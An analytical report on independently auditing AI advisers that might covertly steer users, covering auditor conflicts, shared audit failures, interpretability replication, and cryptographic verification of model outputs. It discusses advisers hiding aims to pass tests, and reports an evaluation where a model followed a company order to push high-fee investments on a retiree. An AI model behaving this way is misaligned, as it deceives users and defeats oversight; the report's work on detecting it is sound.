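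Embedded evaluation also differs from the Gujarat model in how much time auditors spend with the people they audit. An auditor in Gujarat spent about a day at a plant in each of three seasons, whereas an embedded evaluator shares an office with the people under examination for months. That gives the evaluator much better information and more chances to hear about an order to bias the adviser. But the evaluator also develops social ties to people whose project an adverse report might end. Rotating evaluators would weaken those ties, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

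### Accenture, METR and a small pool of people

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, led by its AI business Faculty. They are to test models and their safeguards and assess whether models pursue the aims their developer intends. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It acknowledges that there are not yet any standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, or a settled way to fund them.

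Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times, although Anthropic says pooled or government money should eventually replace this. The two companies were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group in December 2025, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on its Claude models. Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity product it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty's evaluators reported that Claude steered its users, they would damage a product that thousands of their own colleagues at Accenture sell.

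On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what independence should mean. They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture's arrangement conflicts with the condition about other business, but nothing published suggests that its fee depends on what it finds.

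An auditor could meet all of the letter's conditions even if the developer chose the auditor, paid a flat fee and decided each year whether to renew the contract. Auditors would then still profit from a reputation for leniency, which was the weakness in the ordinary Gujarat system.

Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It has the staff and money to build a large team quickly, which small nonprofits don't. Its contract isn't exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so it may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators. It also doesn't depend on a single developer, since it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before Anthropic's, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But because it sells both companies' models, it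 has a reason to avoid any finding that would frighten customers away from AI advisers in general.

METR lacks these commercial ties. Its rules bar it from taking money from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and it planned to cover the costs of its own embedded work at Anthropic. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such links are weaker evidence of bias than a contract would be, but refusing fees doesn't answer the objection, because donors and former colleagues can also influence an organisation. METR also depends on AI companies for access, and an evaluator might soften a report just to keep it.

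Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because the same few people are qualified for both kinds of work. Most of the expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, as Fortune (2026) notes in an article in favour of independent verification. A strict ban on hiring former developers would exclude many of the people who know where to look. Future jobs may be a bigger danger than past ones. An auditor who hopes to join the developer has a reason to please it, while one who left on bad terms may have a reason to be harsh. Making auditors wait before joining a company they have examined would deal with the incentive to please a future employer, but auditors would need better pay to accept the wait. Publishing each auditor's past employers, shareholdings and job negotiations would cost less and would let readers judge for themselves.

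### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an auditor with no ties to a developer needs the developer's employees to speak freely. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company had been looking for the source of a September article about its model Astra. The article described a design that reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about its internal designs. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages on the app Signal to disappear.

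OpenAI says it didn't dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes a statement from the company's research leaders, who said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information or policies were involved. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to working with them.

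The researchers deny leaking and believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter cited in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it.

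Wang's case seems to have been different. By her account in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*, the stated reason was her access to a manager's email. She says she received it for recruitment work and asked for it to be removed when that work ended. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the manager immediately.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on secret designs, and to withhold the evidence to protect employees' privacy. But a company using a pretext would also have reason to withhold details. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, which he thinks is to be expected given the company's record. That record justifies suspicion, but it doesn't establish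 what happened here.

The dismissals could make audits less reliable whichever side is right. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An engineer who remembered being told to bias an adviser might keep quiet if colleagues had lost their jobs for reasons nobody could explain. Competent, honest auditors could then interview everyone on the team and still report no sign of steering.

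Written rules would give employees some protection. Anthropic has said that its staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An employee can follow such a rule, and a tribunal could later decide whether they did. However, this rule wouldn't have permitted the leak that OpenAI suspected, which concerned a model's architecture.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

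Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying auditors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run such a fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Having a nonprofit run it would reduce the legal risk of competitors pooling their resources. But if contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked a report could threaten to leave. If six companies contributed equally, one departure would remove a sixth of the budget. A compulsory levy would prevent this if legislators set it for years at a time.

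Common funding also doesn't settle who picks the auditor. Duflo and colleagues point out that factories could still have shopped around for a friendly auditor if a central pool had paid. So if a levy funds the audits, somebody other than the developer also needs to assign the auditors. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, ask each for its conflicts of interest, and draw lots among those who remain. Developers would object to being forced to show their most valuable secrets to people they hadn't vetted. They could be allowed to reject an auditor for a stated security reason, but the public body would decide whether the reason was good enough, because an unlimited right of rejection would give the choice back to the developers.

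The developers or the government might put pressure on the public body. Drawing lots in public would make it harder to send a favoured auditor to a particular company, but officials could still manipulate the list of auditors in the draw.

Licensing does not guarantee honest audits. Gujarat licensed its auditors and made rotation compulsory, but they still falsified reports on a large scale. As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. The approved bodies could compete for developers by being lenient. As introduced, another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. This would create a way to punish auditors, but would not determine who hires and pays them.

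A licence does most good when auditors could really lose it. After the Enron scandal, a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, whose collapse had reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. If a country had only three organisations able to inspect a model's internals, its regulator would hesitate to ban one, and all three would know it. Until the field grows, fines or suspensions of individual auditors would be more credible threats.

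A standards board could impose penalties of that kind. The United States created one for financial auditors through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Duflo and colleagues describe it as a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, and that investigates and fines auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal didn't become law. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

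A board for AI audits would have to set standards while the methods were still unreliable. If it approved one kind of probe too early, auditors who followed the rules could all miss problems in the same advisers. The board could more safely start with rules for auditors' conduct, requiring them to disclose their interests, keep records and report their tools' error rates.

Governments could instead employ the auditors. Civil servants don't need the developer's business, and a state can compel companies to open their records. But a government may want its national AI industry to succeed, or advisers to favour its own views. A foreign government can also block its auditors' access to models for political reasons. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the Trump administration blocked the transfer of American models to the UK's AI Security Institute, then lifted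 the block so that the institute could again test them early.

Legal protection for disclosure would help under any of these systems. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked employers not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns and to support an anonymous channel to the public and regulators. Developers worry that a broad right to disclose would cover people who leak valuable designs. A narrower law could protect anyone who tells an authorised auditor or a regulator what they know, and require the employer to show that a later dismissal had another cause. It would also make disputes like the one at OpenAI easier to resolve, because a court could see the evidence without publishing it.

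Outside researchers also need protection, since many companies' terms of service forbid the tests that would expose a fault. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies promise not to penalise good-faith research, even when it leads to criticism of them, while researchers agree to protect users' privacy and avoid harm. Speakers at a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for such safe harbours. The proposal would bring in many more testers whom the developer hadn't chosen, but it wouldn't by itself let them examine a model's internals.

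### What laws and accords leave open

The European Union's Code of Practice guides developers in complying with the EU's AI Act. It requires developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access to test them, according to a January 2026 Fortune article, though the Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of the companies' own evaluation procedures. Free access helps evaluators who have little money, but it doesn't pay their salaries or stop a developer from favoring evaluators it expects to be lenient.

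In the United States, supporters of the proposed FRONTIER Act hope to turn independent verification into a profession. The Fortune article promoting the bill compares this to financial auditing and predicts that insurers will begin relying on the results. Insurers would have a reason to prefer strict verifiers, because they lose money when a verifier wrongly calls a system safe. This incentive would work for hacking or accidents, where victims make claims. It would be much weaker for AI advisers, because people steered towards a moral view don't usually know it and have no obvious loss to claim for. Financial auditing also shows that a mature and respected profession can fail, as Enron's auditor did.

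Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with the White House in late September 2026. Press reports of the signing mention internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and TVN24 notes that it has no enforcement mechanism. A company could therefore hire an auditor it does other business with, replace one who was too critical, or drop the arrangement, and face only bad publicity.

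About a month later, scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called voluntary commitments insufficient and asked for a new institution to set safety standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. They want the register to be public eventually. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both men, refused to sign because he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering mistakes. Even if he is right, someone outside the company has to be able to establish that the incidents were mistakes. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the existing AI Act is enough to manage the risk of uncontrolled AI systems. An adviser that steered people would be a different problem, because it could be working exactly as its developer intended.

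## Independent replication and shared errors

An assembly that solves the problems of choosing and paying an auditor may still have only one report. A second auditor might catch or repeat a mistake in that report, depending on how much the two inspections have in common.

### What repeating an inspection can check

"Replication" can mean several procedures, and each tests a different link in the chain between an AI adviser and the people who rely on it.

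| Procedure | Link that it checks | A fault that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone re-runs the first auditor's analysis on the same data | The report: whether the data and code really give the published result | The auditor chose a cut-off that almost no model would exceed |
| A second team inspects the model with the same tool | The auditor: whether carelessness, dishonesty or an odd choice produced the verdict | The tool detects play-acting instead of steering |
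| A second team uses a different tool and its own test data | The tool: whether the finding depends on one method | The developer gave both teams the wrong model |

Even re-running earlier work can be useful. Cooney and colleagues did so and found a coding discrepancy that had inflated the reported performance of a well-known lie detector. But none of these procedures tests the version that advises the public, so at least one team should also check whether that version behaves like the one the developer supplied.

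Results are harder to compare when auditors use different methods. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, made this complaint about current evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. A single standard method would make results easier to compare, but it could mislead all the auditors at once.

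### How much a second clean verdict adds

Suppose again that an honest auditor clears 95 per cent of sincere advisers and 10 per cent of steering ones, and that each auditor has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. Each auditor then clears a sincere adviser with probability *p* and a steering one with probability *q*:

*p* = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.9525

*q* = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145

One clean verdict multiplies the odds that the adviser is sincere by *p*/*q*, or about 6.6. If two auditors err independently, two clean verdicts multiply the odds by *p*²/*q*², or about 43. An assembly that started at even odds would then be almost 98 per cent sure.

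Now add a 2 per cent chance that a single fault makes both auditors clear anything. This is a common-cause failure: one fault that makes several apparently separate auditors wrong together. If *s* is its probability, the factor becomes:

[(1 − *s*)*p*² + *s*] / [(1 − *s*)*q*² + *s*] = 0.909 / 0.0406 ≈ 22

The shared fault hardly affects the top of the fraction, because both auditors would probably have cleared a sincere adviser anyway. It nearly doubles the bottom, because independent auditors would both clear a steering adviser only about 2 per cent of the time. With more auditors, the squares become higher powers, but the shared fault still caps the factor at 1/*s*, which is 50 here, just as the chance of compromise capped a single verdict at 1/*c*.

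| Auditors, all reporting a clean verdict | Factor with no shared fault | Factor with a 2% chance of a shared fault | Factor with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 43 | 22 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 283 | 38 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1,862 | 40 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 12,232 | 39 | 8.1 |
| Ceiling | none | 50 | 10 |

If auditors can share a fault, the factor eventually falls as more auditors are added. Honest auditors sometimes accuse a sincere adviser by mistake, so when a large group unanimously clears an adviser, a shared fault becomes a more likely explanation.

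If the chance of a shared fault is 10 per cent, hiring a third auditor raises the factor only from 7.7 to 8.5, whereas keeping two auditors and halving that chance raises it to 13. At 2 per cent, a third auditor is still well worth having, but a fourth adds little. An assembly should therefore remove the causes of shared faults before it pays for many auditors.

The adviser itself can cause auditors to make the same error. The calculation assumes that honest auditors miss a steering adviser independently of one another. Suppose instead that one steering adviser in ten hides its aims well enough to fool every honest auditor, and that honest auditors catch all the others. Each auditor's miss rate is the same as before, but two clean verdicts now multiply the odds by only about 9.

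### Where shared faults come from

Several things could make auditors of an AI adviser fail together:

- **The developer's supply of the model.** If the developer gives every team the same wrong version, all of them can truthfully report that they found nothing.
- **The detectors' training data.** Auditors who train their probes on the same public examples of models told to lie may all miss an adviser that steers people without being told to.
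- **The AI assistant.** Auditors who delegate the analysis to the same AI system may inherit its blind spots, or any favouritism its developer gave it.
- **The funder.** Two organisations may both have to close if one donor leaves, which gives both a reason not to offend that donor.
- **The school of thought.** Auditors who learned their trade in the same few research groups may all believe that a truthful but one-sided answer isn't steering. Their tests won't reveal the problem if the same people label the test cases. Auditors nominated by rival groups would be less likely to share such a belief.

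An assembly can measure some of this overlap by giving two auditors the same planted-flaw tests and seeing which flaws both miss. If each misses 10 per cent of the flaws and their errors are independent, both should miss the same one about once in 100 tests. If they always miss the same ones, the second auditor adds nothing to the tool's reliability. Confirming that joint misses are rare takes many tests. Two auditors who jointly miss 2 per cent of planted flaws would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 150 tests without a joint miss. Such tests also can't detect a shared funder's influence, which might matter only when a real product is at stake.

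### Honest teams can reach different answers

Even when auditors share no faults, they may disagree for reasons that have little to do with the adviser. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records, covering 146,028 pairs of players and referees, and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine didn't. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (a ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league.

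The analysts' expertise did not readily explain the spread, nor did their prior beliefs or their colleagues' ratings of the analyses. A reader who chose the most qualified team could not have counted on getting the typical answer.

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) examined a task closer to inspecting a model's activations. Seventy teams received the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions, and tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions. Like an auditor using a probe, each team had to process a huge number of measurements and choose a cut-off for a yes or no. No two teams did this in the same way. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent.

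The teams agreed more about the brain activity than about the conclusions. When the researchers pooled the statistical maps that the teams had produced before applying a cut-off, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. This is a good reason for auditors to publish their underlying scores as well as their verdicts. But pooling can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that pooling assumes every team's method is correct. If all the auditors' probes detected play-acting, combining their scores would only measure play-acting more precisely.

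Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute some disagreement between analysts to three pitfalls that analysts can learn to avoid. In the brain-scan study, seven teams produced maps opposite to most of the others on two hypotheses, and at least four of the seven had set up their statistical models incorrectly. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several methods on the same data and checking each on simulated data where the truth is known. Planted-flaw tests would give auditors of an AI adviser the same kind of check.

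AI analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data, which matters if auditors rely on them. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four language models analyse three datasets, including the red-card records, in 4,946 runs. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but the remaining runs still reached opposite conclusions. Depending on the dataset, analysts told to search hard for confirmation supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than analysts told that it was implausible. The instructions still affected conclusions among the runs that the AI auditor had approved.

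Someone who controlled an auditing assistant's instructions could therefore push several auditors towards the same verdict while each analysis looked sound. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes (2026)*, which covers only one task and one dataset, recommends repeating AI analyses many times and using models from at least two providers. Agreeing on a list of analytic choices in advance would be of limited help. According to *ForkSCOPE (2026)*, about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from the AI analyses did not fit their prepared categories, and in one example a choice outside those categories changed the conclusion.

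### Whether interpretability findings reappear

Researchers have tested replication most directly for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into components. Their training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". If the components were already in the model, changing the seed should have little effect on which components training produces.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, but it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. In one case, with about 131,000 components for Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared across seeds. They conclude that a set of components is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the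 model "truly" uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, a small older model, changing only the random seed. Each component was a direction in the space of activations, and they counted it as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. On average, a component reappeared about 75 per cent of the time, though most reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Paulo and Belrose studied a different model and number of components, so the increase from their 30 per cent doesn't show that the tools have improved.

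Removing the components that reappeared damaged the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable components mostly responded to superficial things such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of the activation space each time, so the autoencoders seem to have divided that region in different ways.

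If two auditors each train a sparse autoencoder on an adviser, one may find a component that seems to represent "hide the real aim" and the other may not. A plausible label wouldn't settle which auditor is right, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which automatic labelling gave plausible explanations even for models with random weights. Auditors could train several autoencoders and report only components that keep reappearing. That would exclude many components that arise by chance in a single training run, but a component that reappears every time can still have the wrong label.

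There is less evidence about separate teams using different methods on the same model. The teams that searched for a model's hidden aim had different access, so we can't learn much from their results about whether their tools would produce the same findings. A useful experiment would give several teams the same access to the same models, some of them harmless, and publish every team's scores before revealing the answers.

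### How one compiler can check another

In one case from computer security, people used a second tool to settle a doubt about the first. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into an executable file that a computer can run. A corrupted compiler can insert hidden malicious code into whatever it translates, including new versions of itself. Someone could then read every line of the compiler's source code, find nothing wrong, and still produce a corrupted compiler by using the corrupted one to translate it. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the problem in 1974, and Ken Thompson made it famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

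It looks like a perfect example of the relocation argument, because checking a compiler seems to require another compiler that people must trust. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, shows a way out. Call the suspect compiler A, and the older compiler that supposedly produced it A's parent. The checker also needs a separately built compiler, T, and proceeds in three steps:

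1. Use T to translate the source code of A's parent. Call the resulting program stage 1.
2. Use stage 1 to translate the source code of A. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A's executable, bit by bit.

Stage 1 will look different from the original parent because T generates different instructions, but the two should behave the same because they come from the same source code. They should therefore produce identical files when they translate A's source code. If stage 2 matches A exactly, and certain assumptions hold, A does what its source code specifies. To defeat the test, an attacker would generally also have to corrupt T so that it reproduced the same hidden code.

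Wheeler gives a formal proof and demonstrations with four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small one that someone had deliberately corrupted. The method replaces trust in one compiler with the weaker assumption that two separately built compilers don't share the same corruption. It doesn't show that the source code is harmless, and a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a timestamp in the file.

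Auditors can't do the same for steering. No readable text specifies exactly what an adviser's weights should do, as source code does for a compiler's executable. The nearest equivalent is the training data, but nobody can work out a model's future behaviour by reading it line by line. Retraining the model and getting identical weights would show that the developer had described the training honestly, but the training could still have produced a tendency to steer.

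Two sound inspection tools also need not produce identical results. One might return a score of 0.3 and the other a paragraph in English, and someone has to judge whether they agree. An auditor can still use diversity as Wheeler did, by having different people build the second tool independently with different test data. But agreement between the tools will only make a shared error less likely, whereas an exact match would nearly rule one out.

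### Tests by rival developers and by the public

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with their internal safety tests, and they published the results that August. This was closer to having a second team use a different tool than to re-running the same test. It could check some claims that each company made about its own models, but it covered only behaviour. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's team used a public interface to OpenAI's models and couldn't use tests that required a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's team also used a public interface to Anthropic's models. Testing public models reduced the risk that a developer would supply a special version, although both companies switched off some safety filters external to the models for the tests.

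One of Anthropic's simulations came close to a test for steering. GPT-4.1, acting as a financial adviser, found a company order to favour risky, high-fee investments. It then recommended such a portfolio to a 68-year-old retiree who needed a steady income, and estimated that the fees would rise from about 1 to around 3 per cent. A behavioural test can therefore catch an adviser that openly follows an order to act against its client, but it would probably miss one that behaves well only in tests.

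The exercise also showed how much a verdict can depend on the auditing tool. Anthropic's main automated auditor, built on a version of Claude Opus 4, rated OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as Anthropic's own models on most measures. A second automated auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and looked for problems with less guidance, found no such advantage for o3. Claude models scored the results of both auditors, so the two were less independent of each other than auditors from separate organisations would be.

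Some differences came from the testing tools. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and two of OpenAI's models made clear errors using it in about 6 per cent of all conversations. OpenAI (2025) reports that in one of its own tests, Claude models did about as well as OpenAI's reasoning models once researchers allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. Both companies warned against precise comparisons between their models.

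Rivals have a reason to look for each other's faults, but a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return. These two companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to be only a small part of their safety testing, because these take so much work to organise. They suggest that releasing test materials openly may reach more evaluators.

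Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat an inspection of an open-weight model's internals, because the developer has published the weights. Paulo and Belrose could study how sparse autoencoders behave on Llama 3 8B without asking its developer for permission. Every auditor can download the same file, so a developer can't secretly give one of them a special version. If two auditors disagree, a third can run both analyses.

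But openness doesn't guarantee independence. People who download the same popular probe will all repeat its mistakes. The developer may publish the weights but not the training data, and a company that offers the model to the public may add instructions that nobody has inspected. Publishing the weights also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards or retrain it to steer people. Results from an open model may not apply to a closed one, so public inspection of one adviser is weak evidence about another.

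### When auditors disagree

If one auditor clears an adviser and another reports signs of steering, the adverse verdict outweighs the clean one under the same illustrative numbers. The clean verdict multiplies the odds of sincerity by 6.6, and the adverse one divides them by 18. An assembly that started at even odds should then consider the adviser only about 27 per cent likely to be sincere. Counting votes would also mislead the assembly, because the probability after two clean verdicts and one adverse one is about 71 per cent, lower than the 87 per cent after a single clean verdict.

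But a single objection shouldn't disqualify an adviser forever. If an adviser is sincere, at least one member of a panel of five such auditors would still wrongly accuse it about 22 per cent of the time. After an objection, people should suspend their reliance on the adviser for irreversible decisions and investigate why the auditors disagree.

The auditors should first confirm that they examined the same weights under the same instructions. They can then exchange their raw scores, re-run each other's analyses and try both tools on the same sealed set of test models. An auditor who has made a plain mistake should publicly withdraw the verdict. The assembly shouldn't keep hiring more auditors to get a majority that approves.

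If both tools do well on the test models but give conflicting results about the adviser, the auditors can't answer the question with current methods, and the suspension should continue until they have better ones that can. Sometimes the auditors will agree about what the model does but disagree about whether it counts as steering. Further inspection won't resolve that disagreement, so the assembly has to decide what kinds of influence it will accept.

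## What can be checked without taking an auditor's word

An audit report on an AI adviser contains claims about computations, such as "we ran this test on these weights and the probe returned 0.03", and judgements about what the results mean, such as "the adviser doesn't intend to steer anyone". Cryptography and special hardware can verify some of the claims about computations without relying on anyone's word, but the judgements still depend on people.

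### Tying a reply to the audited model

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Auditors can therefore publish the hash of the weights they examined without revealing the weights. A second auditor who receives a file from the developer can compute its hash and check whether it is the same model.

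Members of the public can't do this because they never receive the file. A developer could publish the right fingerprint but answer their questions with a different model. Engineers have built two ways to check that a reply came from the fingerprinted model, one using trusted chips and the other using mathematical proof.

Attested hardware is a processor with a sealed area, or enclave, that even the computer's owner can't look into or alter. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign hashes of the software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such chips as follows:

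1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and test data.
2. The enclave starts, and the auditor and the developer use its signed hashes to confirm that it is running the agreed software.
3. The auditor sends in the test and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that contains the result and the hashes of the model, program and data. This statement goes into a public log.
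5. Later, an enclave loads the model for public use and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the log. With each reply, it signs a statement linking the model, the test result, the question and the answer.

Schnabl and colleagues ran ordinary benchmarks, which measure only a model's answers. Because the enclave holds the weights, a test program could also record activations and apply a probe to them without the auditor ever needing a copy of the model.

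The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about 48 times the $0.12 that the same model cost on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of running on the slower processor without an enclave. The researchers expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

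*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a similar test that Google has since run on a commercial model, Gemini Flash Lite, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the test questions, so it couldn't have trained the model on them.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

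A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a computation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs or relying on a trusted chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the three parts that most such proofs of AI computations share. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights and lets the provider later prove individual facts about them. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. The third part, the sumcheck protocol, is used to check the enormous sums that make up most of a model's computation.

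Suppose the provider claims that about a billion terms, or 2³⁰, add up to a certain total. The checker can test this claim without redoing the sum. In each round, the provider sends a short polynomial. The checker confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current total, then picks a random number *r*. The polynomial's value at *r* becomes the new total, for a sum with half as many terms. After 30 rounds, only one value is left, and the checker verifies it using the commitment.

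A provider who starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the checker chooses at random among *N* numbers, a false total passes all 30 rounds with probability at most 30*d*/*N*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses an *N* of about 2¹²⁴, which makes this probability negligible.

The work falls mainly on the provider. These are the costs that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026, including a figure for the older system zkLLM that Xia and colleagues give:

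| System | Model | Reported cost | Main weakness for auditing an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Users must trust the chip's vendor |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Slow, and covers a simplified version of the model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | About 20,000 proofs would leak secret weights |
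| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens per second | At most 1,024 tokens of text |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds for one proof | Tolerates many altered tokens at its default settings |

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the same text normally. That is far too much computation for every casual question, but an assembly might accept it for advice on a decision that binds later generations.

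Solberg notes that FlashProve by default proves only one token per request. Another setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as complete, so a provider could cut an adviser off before it gave the case against its conclusion. Sable checks every token, the point where the reply stops, and the random choices made in generating it. But each use reveals a little about the model's weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

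Another difficulty is that these proofs mostly concern a modified model. Ordinary AI services use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware, while FlashProve and Sable prove statements about whole-number versions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number version at every token. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original about the likeliest next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. If auditors examine the original and the public uses the whole-number version, a clean verdict applies to a slightly different model from the one the public uses. The auditors would have to examine the version that people will use.

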